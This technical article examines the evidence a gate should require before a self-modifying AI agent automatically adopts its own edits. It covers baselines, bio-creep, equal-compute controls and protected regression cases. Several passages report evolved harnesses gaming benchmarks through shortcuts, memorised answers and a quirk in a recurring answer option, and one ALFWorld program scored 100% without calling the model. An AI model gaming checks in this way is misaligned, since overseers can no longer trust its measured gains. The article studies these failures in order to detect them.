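# Evidence required before a self-modifying AI agent may adopt its own changes automatically

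## What a self-modifying agent changes, and what it means to adopt a change

A self-modifying AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that rewrites parts of itself and then runs with the changes. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model reads the state of a task, calls a tool (such as a web search, a shell command, or a payment system), reads the result, and continues until a stopping rule ends the run. The *harness* is everything around the model that shapes this loop: prompts, tools, memory, program code, and the orchestration that determines what runs when. Engineers used to write and repair harnesses by hand, but in a growing number of systems the agent writes the repairs, and a separate program accepts or rejects them without a person reviewing each one.

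The program that accepts or rejects each change is the *gate*. Its decisions matter more than an ordinary test result because an accepted change affects every later run, including those in which the agent writes its next change. How much evidence a gate should require is unsettled. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists improving the harness without regression (breaking what used to work) among the field's open problems. The field is also very young. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and 74% of them dated from 2026, though the search favoured recent work.

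### The parts an agent can change

An *artifact* is any persistent part of an agent that a process can change and keep. The smallest kind is a memory note. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* quotes a note that an experimental system wrote for its own later use: "Gen55 has best accuracy but is too harsh." In the same note, the system recommended combining Gen55 with Gen64, a better balanced version.

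In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents edited their own instructions, the text that the model receives at the start of every task. One agent, running on the model MiniMax M2.5, began with an instruction to look for the smallest relevant place to edit. It replaced this with an instruction to identify the output file the task requires and create a first version of it as early as possible.

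A skill file is a written procedure for one type of work that the agent loads when a task calls for it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that the small model GPT-5.4-nano's score on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, rose from 29.89% to 66.19% after a method called SkillOpt-Lite revised its skill text.

Agents can also write tools. In a demonstration that Wei and colleagues describe, the coding agent Codex made itself spreadsheet tools for batch lookup and summaries. Tool calls on the first task fell from 13 to 3, but the task took 54.9% longer and used 15.7% more tokens, the word fragments providers use to meter model text. The savings began with the second task. This was one public demonstration without repeated runs, so the exact figures should be given little weight. Still, the result is a warning to anyone designing a gate,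 because a gate that tested the tools on a single task would have rejected them.

An agent can make a larger change by rewriting its program code. The coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrote their own workflow to make several attempts at a problem and have another model pick the best. Finally, an agent can change its model's weights, the numbers set during training. STaR, a method in the survey by Chen and colleagues, trains a model further on reasoning that the model itself generated.

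Most of the experiments discussed here do not change the model's weights. Retraining is expensive, and Wei and colleagues add that people can read instructions and code, compare versions and track what changed, whereas tracing a difference in behaviour between two sets of weights can take further controlled experiments.

Each of these is an artifact because it lasts. Chen and colleagues order changes by how long they survive: a corrected answer disappears with the task, weights updated on the fly last for a session, and changes to harness and skills accumulate indefinitely. Routine record-keeping also falls outside the definition. An agent modifies itself when it distils a reusable procedure from a log, but not when it merely appends to that log under a fixed rule.

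### One cycle, from failure to adoption

Self-Harness provides a simple example of the whole cycle. The version of the agent in use at the start is the *incumbent*. It attempts a set of tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench-2.0, which an agent solves by typing commands in an isolated computer environment. A *verifier*, here the benchmark's own tests, marks each run as pass or fail. On one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset. It explored the dataset at length and stopped without writing the answer file.

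The system then gives each failure a three-part signature: what the verifier finally rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and which general habit lay behind it. It groups only failures with identical signatures, so two runs that both timed out stay apart if they did so for different reasons. The same model that failed then receives these groups, along with a list of the parts it may edit, records of behaviour worth preserving and summaries of earlier attempts. It writes several distinct *candidates*, each with a short note on the failure it targets, the part it edits, its expected effect and what it might break.

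The gate runs every candidate on two sets of tasks. The *held-in* tasks supplied the failures. The *held-out* tasks never reached the model that wrote the edit. Write Δ_in and Δ_ho for the change in the number of passes on each set, candidate minus incumbent. The gate accepts a candidate only if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is above zero.

A candidate that gains ten passes on one set but loses one on the other is rejected. The procedure logs rejected candidates without applying them and merges accepted ones into the next incumbent, from which the cycle repeats. With MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench, it accepted three edits, and the pass rate over 64 tasks rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. On the counting task, the new version worked out the number, wrote the file and read it back before stopping. Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure with three models on three benchmarks, and all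 nine final harnesses beat their starting points on both sets.

In the last step, if several candidates pass in the same round, the system merges them and adopts the combination without first putting it through the gate. The next round measures the combination, but by then it is already the incumbent. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, name patches that pass alone and fail together as a recurring warning sign, and some of the systems they compare therefore validate the merged version as well. That seems plainly right, because the evidence should concern the version that will run.

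### Proposing, trying out, adopting

*Proposing* a change means writing a candidate without altering anything in use. *Provisional use* means running the candidate to collect evidence while the incumbent remains the version of record. *Adoption* means the candidate replaces the incumbent and shapes later work. Self-Harness separates these stages clearly. In other systems they are harder to tell apart, and a system can adopt a change without having a step called adoption.

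*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a software-repair agent that changes its own tools while it runs. A tool that the agent writes during a task and discards at the end puts only that task at risk, but if the system stores the tool and loads it next time, it has adopted the tool. The tool should therefore have to pass a gate before the system stores it for reuse.

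Wei and colleagues sensibly distinguish keeping a candidate in an archive for further search from adopting it, which requires promoting it into the runtime that later tasks use. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a growing archive of agent versions and admits any new version that compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score. A low bar for the archive is defensible as long as archived agents do no work outside the laboratory. It can also help the search. In one run, the best agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, and a rule requiring improvement at every step would have ended that lineage.

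Turbo Harness, one of the systems in Shah and Kathrotia's comparison, trains a small model to write a custom patch for each incoming task. Each patch can be discarded after its task, but the model remains in use. The evidence therefore has to cover the model's patches in general, because testing any one patch shows little about the others.

Provisional use also has consequences when the work is real. A coding agent can fail a trial in a sealed container without affecting anything outside it, but in a trial on live customers the agent sends real money, and restoring the incumbent does not bring it back. Wei and colleagues point out that rollback covers only the effects that the recovery system was built to reverse.

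### From proof to measurement

The oldest exact answer to the question of evidence is also the strictest. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine holds a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial program, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function that assigns a value to its expected future. A built-in searcher produces pairs of a rewriting program and a proof. The machine runs the program once it has proved a theorem of the form

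u(rewrite now) > u(continue unchanged).

The right-hand side, continuing unchanged, includes continuing to search, so the theorem has to account for every alternative the searcher might still find, as well as the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites. Schmidhuber gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine changes itself as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse. In either version, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, however good.

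In practice, requiring a proof excludes nearly every change. Whether a coding agent benefits from an extra testing tool depends on the model's training and the task, and nobody can derive that from axioms. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests changes on a benchmark instead of proving that they help. In the main experiment, each new version attempted 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code, and the strongest versions attempted 200 in total. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, which spans several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

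The procedure for choosing which versions to develop and the mechanism that generates instructions for improvement both stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that mechanism modifiable too. By 2026, rewriting whole harnesses had become its own research area, and Shah and Kathrotia compare seventeen systems. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey with the same title as the one by Chen and colleagues, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that such systems can retain useful changes but that nobody has yet demonstrated reliably accelerating self-improvement.

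Something went missing in the exchange. A proof holds for the machine's whole remaining life, given the axioms. A benchmark score holds for the tasks that somebody ran. A proof is also certain, whereas a language model can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so a useless change will sometimes look like a gain. Adopting a candidate that is in truth no better than the incumbent is a *false adoption*, an error that a consistent proof system with true axioms and the strict inequality rules out. (Statistical methods can at least bound its probability.)

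Zhang and colleagues also drop the guarantee about later rewrites and instead assume that a higher coding score indicates a better ability to modify code, including the agent's own. This is plausible for programming but doesn't hold for other tasks. The Decoder reports that the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored close to zero on other kinds of task unless people adjusted it by hand.

Giving up the proof requirement loses less than it might seem to, because a proof was only as good as the utility function and axioms it relied on. A machine with a badly chosen utility function would have adopted changes proven to serve the wrong goal. The same problem of whether the verifier can be trusted now arises with benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient" as indicators of progress.

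### Superiority, non-inferiority and held-out tasks

Schmidhuber's two inequalities have counterparts in statistics. Let p_I be the incumbent's true success rate, meaning its rate over an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind, and let p_C be the candidate's. A *superiority test* requires convincing evidence that the candidate is better, or p_C − p_I > 0. A *non-inferiority test* requires convincing evidence that p_C − p_I > −m, where the *non-inferiority margin* m is the largest loss that still counts as "not worse". If the incumbent succeeds 70% of the time and the margin is two percentage points, a non-inferiority test requires convincing evidence that the candidate succeeds more than 68% of the time.

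The relaxed theorem did without a margin, but a test needs one because measurement cannot establish that a candidate is exactly "at least as good" as the current version. If the two versions are equally good, chance alone will put the candidate slightly behind in roughly half of all trials, and even a trial that puts it ahead cannot exclude a tiny loss. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how large a loss is tolerable.

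Failing to find harm is weak evidence that a change is harmless. Five test runs without a visible loss do not rule out quite a large one. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the candidate is not worse than the current version by more than a set margin.

A superiority test suits an edit meant to solve more tasks. A non-inferiority test suits an edit with some other benefit, such as halving the prompt's length, and it also suits anything an edit was supposed to leave unchanged. The Self-Harness rule resembles a combination of the two, since it requires a gain on one set and no loss on the other. But it compares raw counts, so a single extra or missing pass counts as a gain or a loss, and its only safeguard against chance differences is running each candidate twice.

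Held-out tasks guard against a separate danger, that an edit improves results only on the tasks used to develop it. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which an unrestricted search reached the highest score on its development tasks but brought almost no gain on unfamiliar ones and more than doubled the tokens used per task. A gate based only on development-task scores would have selected that version.

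A stronger check tests the agent on tasks from a different source. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot without training on its tasks, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. But held-out tasks become less reliable with reuse. Wei and colleagues note that Self-Harness uses the same held-out set round after round, and that each use leaks a little information about the set into the changes that are kept.

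### A refund agent

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. It solves 70% of its test tasks. Its refund instructions are to look up the order by the number the customer gives, issue the refund if the order arrived within the last 30 days, and pass the case to a member of staff if no order matches.

In many of the failed tasks, the customer mistypes the order number. The agent hands these cases over although it could have solved them, so it proposes an edit to the last instruction: if no order matches, search by the customer's e-mail address and refund the most recent order. In a trial, the edited agent solves 74% of the tasks.

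The edit addresses a real weakness. It also refunds the wrong item when a customer has two recent orders, it is silent about the 30-day limit on the new path, and it may pay out to a person who merely knows somebody else's address. The score of 74% is compatible with all of that. Before the edit goes live without human approval, the gate needs answers to these questions:

- Which stored version does the 70% belong to, and did both versions run with the same model, tools and tasks?
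- Which failures did the edit repair, and did it break refunds or refusals that the agent used to get right?
- Could four points be luck, given the number of test runs and the number of other edits the agent has already tried?
- For which model, which tools and which kinds of request does the result hold?
- Does the verifier check that the right customer got the right amount, or only that the conversation ended with a refund?
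- Could someone who was not there reconstruct the decision six months later from what the system stored?
- Did anyone with authority over the shop's money agree in advance to changes of this kind, or only to changes of wording?

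## The baseline: which version a change must beat

The refund agent's edit scored 74% against 70% for the version in use. This comparison is meaningful only if the 70% came from one specific version run under known conditions. A *named baseline* is a stored record of five things: an identifier for the exact version of the artifact, the model, the settings (such as reasoning effort and time limits), the task set, and the compute allowance, which is how many attempts, tokens or tool calls each task may use. The gate must set all five before anyone runs the candidate.

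"Better than before" leaves all five open, and any of them can shift a score by as much as a typical edit does. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports several measurements of the same unmodified harness. With Claude Opus 4.6, it solved 69.9% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired edition of the terminal tasks that Self-Harness used, but only 63.3% of the 34 tasks set aside for testing. A candidate that scored 66% would look worse than the first figure and better than the second. On the same task set, GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in another, even though each figure averages two runs. If the baseline can be chosen after the candidate is scored, a candidate that improves nothing can pass with 58%.

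The baseline should use the same settings the agent will run with. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) compared evolved harnesses with the initial one on text-based games, using the same model and inference settings for both. Zhou also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play, so that longer reasoning could not account for a gain. On one game, BabyAI, the evolved harness gained 39.3 percentage points of progress. Anyone who runs the agent with reasoning on needs a new baseline, because the harness might supply planning that the model would otherwise have done itself.

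### The original, the incumbent, or everything adopted so far

Requiring a change to beat a baseline doesn't settle which version the baseline should be. After a dozen adopted changes, an agent has its original version, its current version and several in between, one of which may have the best score.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this choice for software that reads medical tests. The US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree a procedure for changes in advance and then deploy updates under it without further review. Feng and colleagues simulated six such procedures on a classifier that sorts patients into ill and healthy. They scored the classifier on sensitivity (the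 share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update counted as acceptable relative to a reference version if it was at most 0.05 worse on each measure and better on at least one.

Blind approves every update and Fixed approves none after the first version. Reset compares each update with the version approved most recently, and Baseline compares it with the original. BAC, short for "bad approval count", requires an update to be acceptable relative to every version approved so far. BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same demand but also designates an approved version as a benchmark when it proves superior to the previous benchmark, and each new benchmark allows later tests to be less strict. (BAC and BABR also limit the total error across a series of tests, using the kind of error budget discussed in a later section.)

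The researchers designed two of their simulations to make the policies fail. In the "gradual decline" simulation, each of up to 200 proposals was 0.025 worse than the current version on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles with each proposal. In the "rise and fall" simulation, proposals improved for fifteen steps and then alternately declined and improved for ten steps at a time, up to step 100. The table gives averages over 50 repetitions. A bad approval installs a version that is unacceptable relative to some earlier approved version. The count of bad approvals is the highest average for any 15-step window.

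| Policy | Reference version | Gradual decline: final specificity / sensitivity | Bad approvals | Rise and fall: final specificity / sensitivity | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | none | not reported | not reported | 0.712 / 0.711 | 15.00 |
| Reset | the incumbent | 0.719 / 0.715 | 1.18 | 0.801 / 0.801 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | the original | 0.778 / 0.779 | 0.06 | 0.749 / 0.749 | 6.30 |
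| BAC | every approved version | 0.781 / 0.778 | 0.00 | 0.799 / 0.799 | 0.00 |
| BABR | every approved version | 0.782 / 0.777 | 0.00 | 0.799 / 0.799 | 0.00 |
| Fixed | no updates allowed | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.00 | 0.697 / 0.697 | 0.00 |

Reset did badly in the gradual decline because each comparison started from wherever the last one had ended. Suppose both measures begin at 0.80. The first change takes them to 0.775 and 0.8125. This passes, since the loss of 0.025 is within the margin of 0.05 and the other measure has improved. The second change reverses the roles and passes for the same reason, but now both measures stand at 0.7875. Every pair of adoptions costs each measure

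−0.025 + 0.0125 = −0.0125,

so after 20 adoptions both have fallen by 0.125, to 0.675. That is two and a half times the margin, although every single step passed a correctly applied test. More test runs would not help, because no individual test gave a wrong answer.

Feng and colleagues call this *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where a series of drugs, each not much worse than the one before, can end with one much worse than the first. An agent could plausibly drift in the same way. The refund agent is measured by the share of valid claims it pays and the share of invalid claims it refuses, and improving one tends to worsen the other. Edits that alternately make it more generous and stricter could leave it worse on both measures.

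Comparing each version with the original stops this drift almost at once. After the second change, both measures are 0.0125 below where they started and neither has improved, so the version is unacceptable. In the simulation, Baseline adopted just over one change on average, while Reset adopted nearly nine.

But Baseline fails badly once the agent has improved. In the rise-and-fall simulation, the original scored about 0.70 and the proposals soon climbed well above it. When the proposals began to get worse, they still beat the original, so Baseline kept approving them. It adopted about 42 changes, and its performance rose and fell with the quality of the manufacturer's submissions. Reset did well here, with the highest average performance over the whole run, because it does not approve a version that is worse than the incumbent on both measures.

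Requiring acceptability to every earlier version avoids both failures. The drawback is mostly delay. When Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer who retrained the same model on growing data, average specificity over the run was 0.858 for BAC and 0.928 for Blind, but their final versions scored 0.954 and 0.958. With large genuine improvements at every step, the averages were 0.753 and 0.790, and the final scores were again nearly equal. For a gate that adopts changes to an agent with access to money, a short delay seems worth accepting to avoid those failures.

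Running every earlier version also takes much more computation for agents than for classifiers. An old classifier can score a stored set of patient records with little computation, whereas an old agent has to work through every task again. After 20 adoptions, a BAC-style gate would have to run 21 earlier versions for each candidate that passes. BAC tests the oldest versions first and stops at the first failure, but this saves work only on candidates that fail.

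Comparing each candidate with only the incumbent and the original would take fewer comparisons, but it would let an agent lose its progress gradually. The agent could climb from 0.70 to 0.80 and then lose the whole gain through small trades, each acceptable when compared with the incumbent, without ever falling below the original. A better second reference is the latest benchmark in BABR's sense, a version at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on one. A candidate two small trades below that benchmark would be unacceptable. This two-reference rule would require two old versions per candidate instead of 21, but Feng and colleagues did not simulate it, so its error rates are unknown.

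### The best version so far

If a system adopts only changes that improve its score on a single measure, and the scores are exact, the current version is also the best so far. Scores are never exact, however, and many systems compare a candidate with the best *recorded* score.

*Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes an agent framework for legal work, reports a gate of this type. On the ten hardest tasks, the accuracy of candidates varied by several points from one step to the next, while the accuracy of the version the gate retained only rose, from 45.3% to 55.8% with the coding agent Codex running GPT-5.4-mini. The gate also audited each gain before keeping it. Still, the steady rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the highest score so far can never go down, and even purely random scores would produce a rising curve.

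The best recorded score is also likely to be a lucky one. A gate that uses it as the bar will reject later candidates that are actually better, and may already have adopted a version that scored well only by chance. The gate should instead store the best version so far and rerun it alongside each new candidate.

Regulators have also had to choose a reference version. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical products regulator, the NMPA, compares a model updated with new training data to the last registered version. If the difference in performance is statistically significant, the update is a major change and needs a new submission. The manufacturer handles minor updates itself. Because minor updates don't create a new registration, the reference stays fixed, and a long series of them eventually adds up to a significant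 difference. But with few test cases even a large difference may not reach significance, so most changes will be classified as minor if the manufacturer's test set is small.

### Rerunning the incumbent and adopting nothing

Even when the gate has named the right version, a candidate's higher score can still come from something other than the edit. The easiest way to find out how much does is to rerun the unchanged incumbent under the same conditions. A related control is the *no-op*, which goes through the same process as a real change, including any extra prompts and scaffolding, but leaves out the part that is supposed to help.

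Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, tested SEA, an architecture that surrounds a frozen model with up to ten algorithms for steering, search and self-repair and adopts edits through a statistical gate. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, a plain agent using GPT-5.5 solved 28 and the full suite solved 34. The suite also added scaffolding and short strategy hints, which might have helped by themselves. A no-op version, which kept these but turned every algorithm off, solved 29. The fair comparison is therefore 29 to 34, a gain of five tasks instead of six. With GLM 5.2, the no-op solved 24 tasks and the full suite 28.

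The same experiment accidentally included a second no-op run. In one run Sengupta enabled only the algorithm that proposes and gates edits to the harness, and the gate accepted none of them. The agent therefore ran in the control configuration throughout, yet it solved 36 tasks, two more than with the full suite. Sengupta spotted this in the event logs and rightly gave the algorithm no credit, calling the 36 a high draw. But the control run's 29 could also be a low draw. Two runs without any adopted change differed by seven tasks, more than the five-task gain attributed to the suite. The similar result on GLM 5.2 supports the gain slightly, but with one run per configuration it remains unproven. A gate that compared each change with the best score so far, and had stored the 36, would have rejected the full suite.

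The no-op control also doesn't equalize how much work the agent does per task. Under the full suite, the agent called its tests about 50% more often than under the control, and its episodes ran about 1.3 steps longer. If there is a gain, some of it may come from this extra work.

### Giving the baseline the same compute and feedback

An agent that tries five times and keeps the best answer will usually beat one that tries once. If an evolved harness makes extra attempts, or if the process that evolved it used test results unavailable to the baseline, the baseline should be given the same advantages before any improvement is attributed to the harness.

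Wang and colleagues did this on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method had five rounds. *Parallel sampling* made five independent attempts at each task with the initial harness and picked one. *Sequential refinement* made five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the previous one. *Harness evolution* rewrote one shared harness each round for the whole task set, and *harness scaling* rewrote a separate harness for each task. The researchers ran everything twice, once without access to the tasks' tests and once with the tests available both as feedback and for choosing the final answer or harness. The figures are average percentages of tasks solved.

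| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, initial harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Harness evolution with tests beat a single attempt by 2.1 points, which would have looked like an improvement if those were the only two methods compared. Plain repeated attempts over the same five rounds gained 14.4 points. Doubling the number of rounds to ten for Claude Opus 4.6 did not give either way of rewriting the harness a consistent advantage.

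The comparison is somewhat unfair to harness evolution. Parallel sampling with tests needs a reliable test for each task at the moment of use, which the refund agent lacks when a customer writes in. It also requires five attempts on every future task, whereas evolving a harness uses its budget once. For an agent that will keep its changes, the more relevant experiment is the one where Wang and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 tasks, selected a version on 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average over three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution. This result doesn't suggest a gain, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out one of a few points.

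Results on games were very different. In the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it, and it scores higher for completing levels in fewer actions. With Claude Opus 4.8, harness scaling scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for sequential refinement under the same cap of 2,000 actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. On a second set of long games the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The agents wrote themselves tools, such as one that compares two frames of the game, and used each about ten times per game. A real improvement can therefore beat an equal-compute baseline. However, these harnesses adapted to one game at a time, so the results are weak evidence about whether a change would help on the next game.

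Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, turn the equal-compute control into an accounting method. They compare four versions: the initial harness, the initial harness scaled up to the compute that the evolved one uses, the evolved harness, and the evolved harness with its shortcuts disabled. A shortcut is a mechanism that exploits a quirk of the benchmark, such as a table of memorised answers. With S for the score of a version, the total gain splits into

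compute = S(initial, scaled up) − S(initial)

overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts disabled)

remainder = S(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − S(initial, scaled up).

The analysis covered 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method. In the 21 that showed a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra compute for 14%. Those averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 13 of the 21 combinations come from two benchmarks that turned out to have many shortcuts. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, one evolved harness, a 503-line program that never called the language model, scored 100%. On the software tasks of SWE-bench, neither overfitting nor extra compute explained most of the gain.

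Even the remainder may not be real improvement. Ding and colleagues treat it as an upper bound because they can subtract only the shortcuts they find. For two of the models on SWE-bench, the whole gain counted as remainder, yet the evolved harness did worse than the initial one on held-out tasks. Held-out tasks can also make a shortcut look like improvement. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, one recurring option was correct every time it appeared in the tasks used for evolution, and the held-out questions had the same flaw. One evolved harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions containing that option but only 22 of the other 71. A gate comparing total scores would have adopted it. The method also relies on a person to review both the compute match and the disabled shortcuts, so a gate cannot yet run it unattended.

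Versions with the same compute limits can still use different amounts of compute. *RSI-Opt* (2026), which studies agents that improve how they train models, gave its experimental conditions equal opportunities to make decisions and equal caps per run, but notes that this does not equalise the compute used. An agent that stops early gets less help from compute than one that uses its full allowance. The baseline record should therefore include how much compute each version used as well as how much it was allowed.

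### Placebos for memory and for the editor

When the change is a stored memory, adding any text may alter behaviour. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) tests this by starting Minecraft agents on a task with no earlier experience or with related, unrelated or shuffled experience. On a task that involved switching to another species of wood, related experience beat no experience on only one of three measures, by 0.04. It beat the average of the unrelated and shuffled versions on all three, by 0.05 to 0.06. All the confidence intervals included zero, as one would expect from five runs.

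The decision to adopt a memory must rest on a comparison with no added memory. Beating a placebo of random text suggests that the memory's content matters, but a memory can do so merely by being less harmful than the random text. The agent would then be better off without either.

A self-modifying agent may also become better at improving itself. *SelfSearch* (2026) tests this by having the initial agent write every edit, while still carrying the edited agents forward. On SWE-bench Verified, the average success rate was 1.7 percentage points lower for a GPT model and 2.9 lower for a DeepSeek model than with the full method. The evolving editor therefore seems to contribute something, though one of the GPT model's search lineages did slightly better with the editor fixed. Differences of this size are no larger than those between repeated runs in the other experiments above.

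### A change that only cuts cost

Suppose the refund agent proposes a shorter prompt that uses 10% fewer tokens but is not meant to solve more tasks. A gate that requires a higher success rate will reject it, while one that requires only lower token use would accept a prompt that makes the agent give up sooner. The acceptability rule from medical software works well here if token use is one of the measures, because the candidate must then use fewer tokens and stay within the margin on every other measure.

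When a change is meant to save tokens, the equal-compute control should hold the incumbent to the candidate's smaller allowance. Letting the candidate spend the tokens it saved would defeat the purpose. If the old prompt does just as well with a lower token limit, the operator can get the saving by changing a setting, and the edit adds nothing.

Cost cuts are also where bio-creep is most likely, because each can give up a little quality for a visible saving. Suppose the margin is two percentage points, and each edit in a series saves 10% of tokens but lowers the true success rate by one point. With enough test runs, each edit passes against the incumbent. After ten edits, the agent uses about 35% of its original tokens and solves 60% of its tasks instead of 70%. That trade might be acceptable, but nobody decided to make it. Testing against a fixed reference with the same margin would end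 the series by the third edit.

The baseline must also include the period over which the gate counts cost, because some edits, like Codex's spreadsheet tools, bring benefits only in later tasks.

### A baseline whose outside services have changed

The refund agent scored 70% in March. In June the shop's order database got a better search function, and a candidate scored 74%. The incumbent might also score 74% if rerun. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the payment service has become slower since March, a good candidate may time out and score below the incumbent's March result.

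Benchmarks also change over time. According to Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in the previous edition, partly because outside software that the tasks depended on had changed. A score from the old edition therefore can't serve as the baseline for a candidate tested on the new one. Wang and colleagues also count a run as failed when the test environment crashes or a service times out. This convention is reasonable, but it means an outage lowers the score of whichever version is running. Alternating runs of the incumbent and the candidate over the same hours spreads the effect of outages across both.

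Rerunning the incumbent solves most of this problem, as long as changes in the outside world don't alter the ranking of versions. Feng and colleagues simulated both situations with proposals that were worse than the current version on average. BAC made hardly any bad approvals when performance changed over time but the proposals stayed unacceptable throughout. When the ranking kept reversing, bad proposals looked better at certain moments and BAC adopted some of them. Its specificity was then 0.632, compared with 0.772 for never changing anything. They advise checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using such a policy. For an agent, this could mean rerunning a few stored versions from time to time and suspending automatic adoption if their order has changed.

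Sometimes the old version can no longer run because a service it called has shut down. Replaying the service's recorded responses would allow comparisons to continue for a while, but only for recorded requests. Adapting the old version to the new service produces a different version, which needs its own identifier and measurements. The agent then needs a new reference. However, a gate that replaces its fixed reference whenever a service changes becomes Reset on a slower schedule, and after each replacement its comparisons leave out any performance the agent has lost since the previous one. Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can both control errors indefinitely and approve good changes quickly. They suggest that human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with the automatic policy working in between. The loss of a reference version would be a sensible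 occasion for one of those reviews.

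## Gains on failures and losses on what already worked

Even with a fixed baseline, a total score can hide tasks that the edit broke. Suppose the refund agent's test set has 100 tasks, of which the incumbent solves 70 and the candidate 74. The edit may have repaired four tasks and broken none, or it may have repaired 18 and broken 14, a fifth of those that used to work. The gate has to compare results task by task to tell these outcomes apart. It does this by rerunning *protected cases*, which are tasks the incumbent handled well, to see whether the candidate breaks them.

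### Why repairing the original failure is weak evidence

A self-modifying agent usually proposes a change in response to a failed task. Passing that task on a rerun is weak evidence that the change helped, because agents are inconsistent. An agent that solves a task in half its runs will pass the next run after a failure half the time, even without an edit. If the gate reruns three such tasks and keeps any edit that is followed by at least one pass, it will accept a useless edit with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

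The choice of tasks also biases the result. The gate reruns tasks the agent has just failed, and some of those failures were bad luck, so scores on these tasks will tend to rise whatever the edit does. Scores on protected cases will tend to fall, because some of the passes that qualified them were good luck. Both effects are regression to the mean. Rerunning the unedited agent on both groups and using those scores as the baseline removes both biases.

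Showing that a change fixes one task does not show how it affects others. When an agent writes an instruction in response to one conversation, it will usually do better in that conversation, but the model also reads the instruction in every later one. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpsHarness, a system for root cause analysis (RCA) of faults in cloud services. After the agent had repeatedly missed network faults, the system proposed giving network anomalies more weight. The change helped with those cases, but in the next batch the agent blamed the network for processor and memory faults that it used to diagnose correctly.

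### How often a repair breaks something else

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. Their harness scores an agent's work after every turn. When a score stalls or falls and a second check confirms an error, the harness stores the session and posts a notice. The agent then reads the stored session and writes itself a rule, such as verifying the target path before any destructive action. The rule applies provisionally until a separate program, which the agent cannot edit, keeps or removes it.

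The experiments used three benchmarks: AppWorld, in which the agent carries out tasks through simulated apps; Terminal-Bench; and τ²-bench, in which it serves customers of an airline or a shop. The airline and the shop counted as separate task sets, so running four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) on the four task sets gave 16 matched pairs. Each pair compared the agent with and without the harness on the same tasks in the same order.

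To test a rule, the gate replays up to three stored failures and at most two protected cases with the rule added to those already active. It scores each session on several metrics that run from 0 to 1, such as task completion and correct use of tools. Write Δ_j(s) for the change in metric j on session s. The gate keeps the rule only if

Δ_target(s) ≥ 0.05 on at least one failure case, and

Δ_j(s) > −0.05 for every metric on every replayed session.

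A single violation of the second condition rejects the rule, whatever it repaired.

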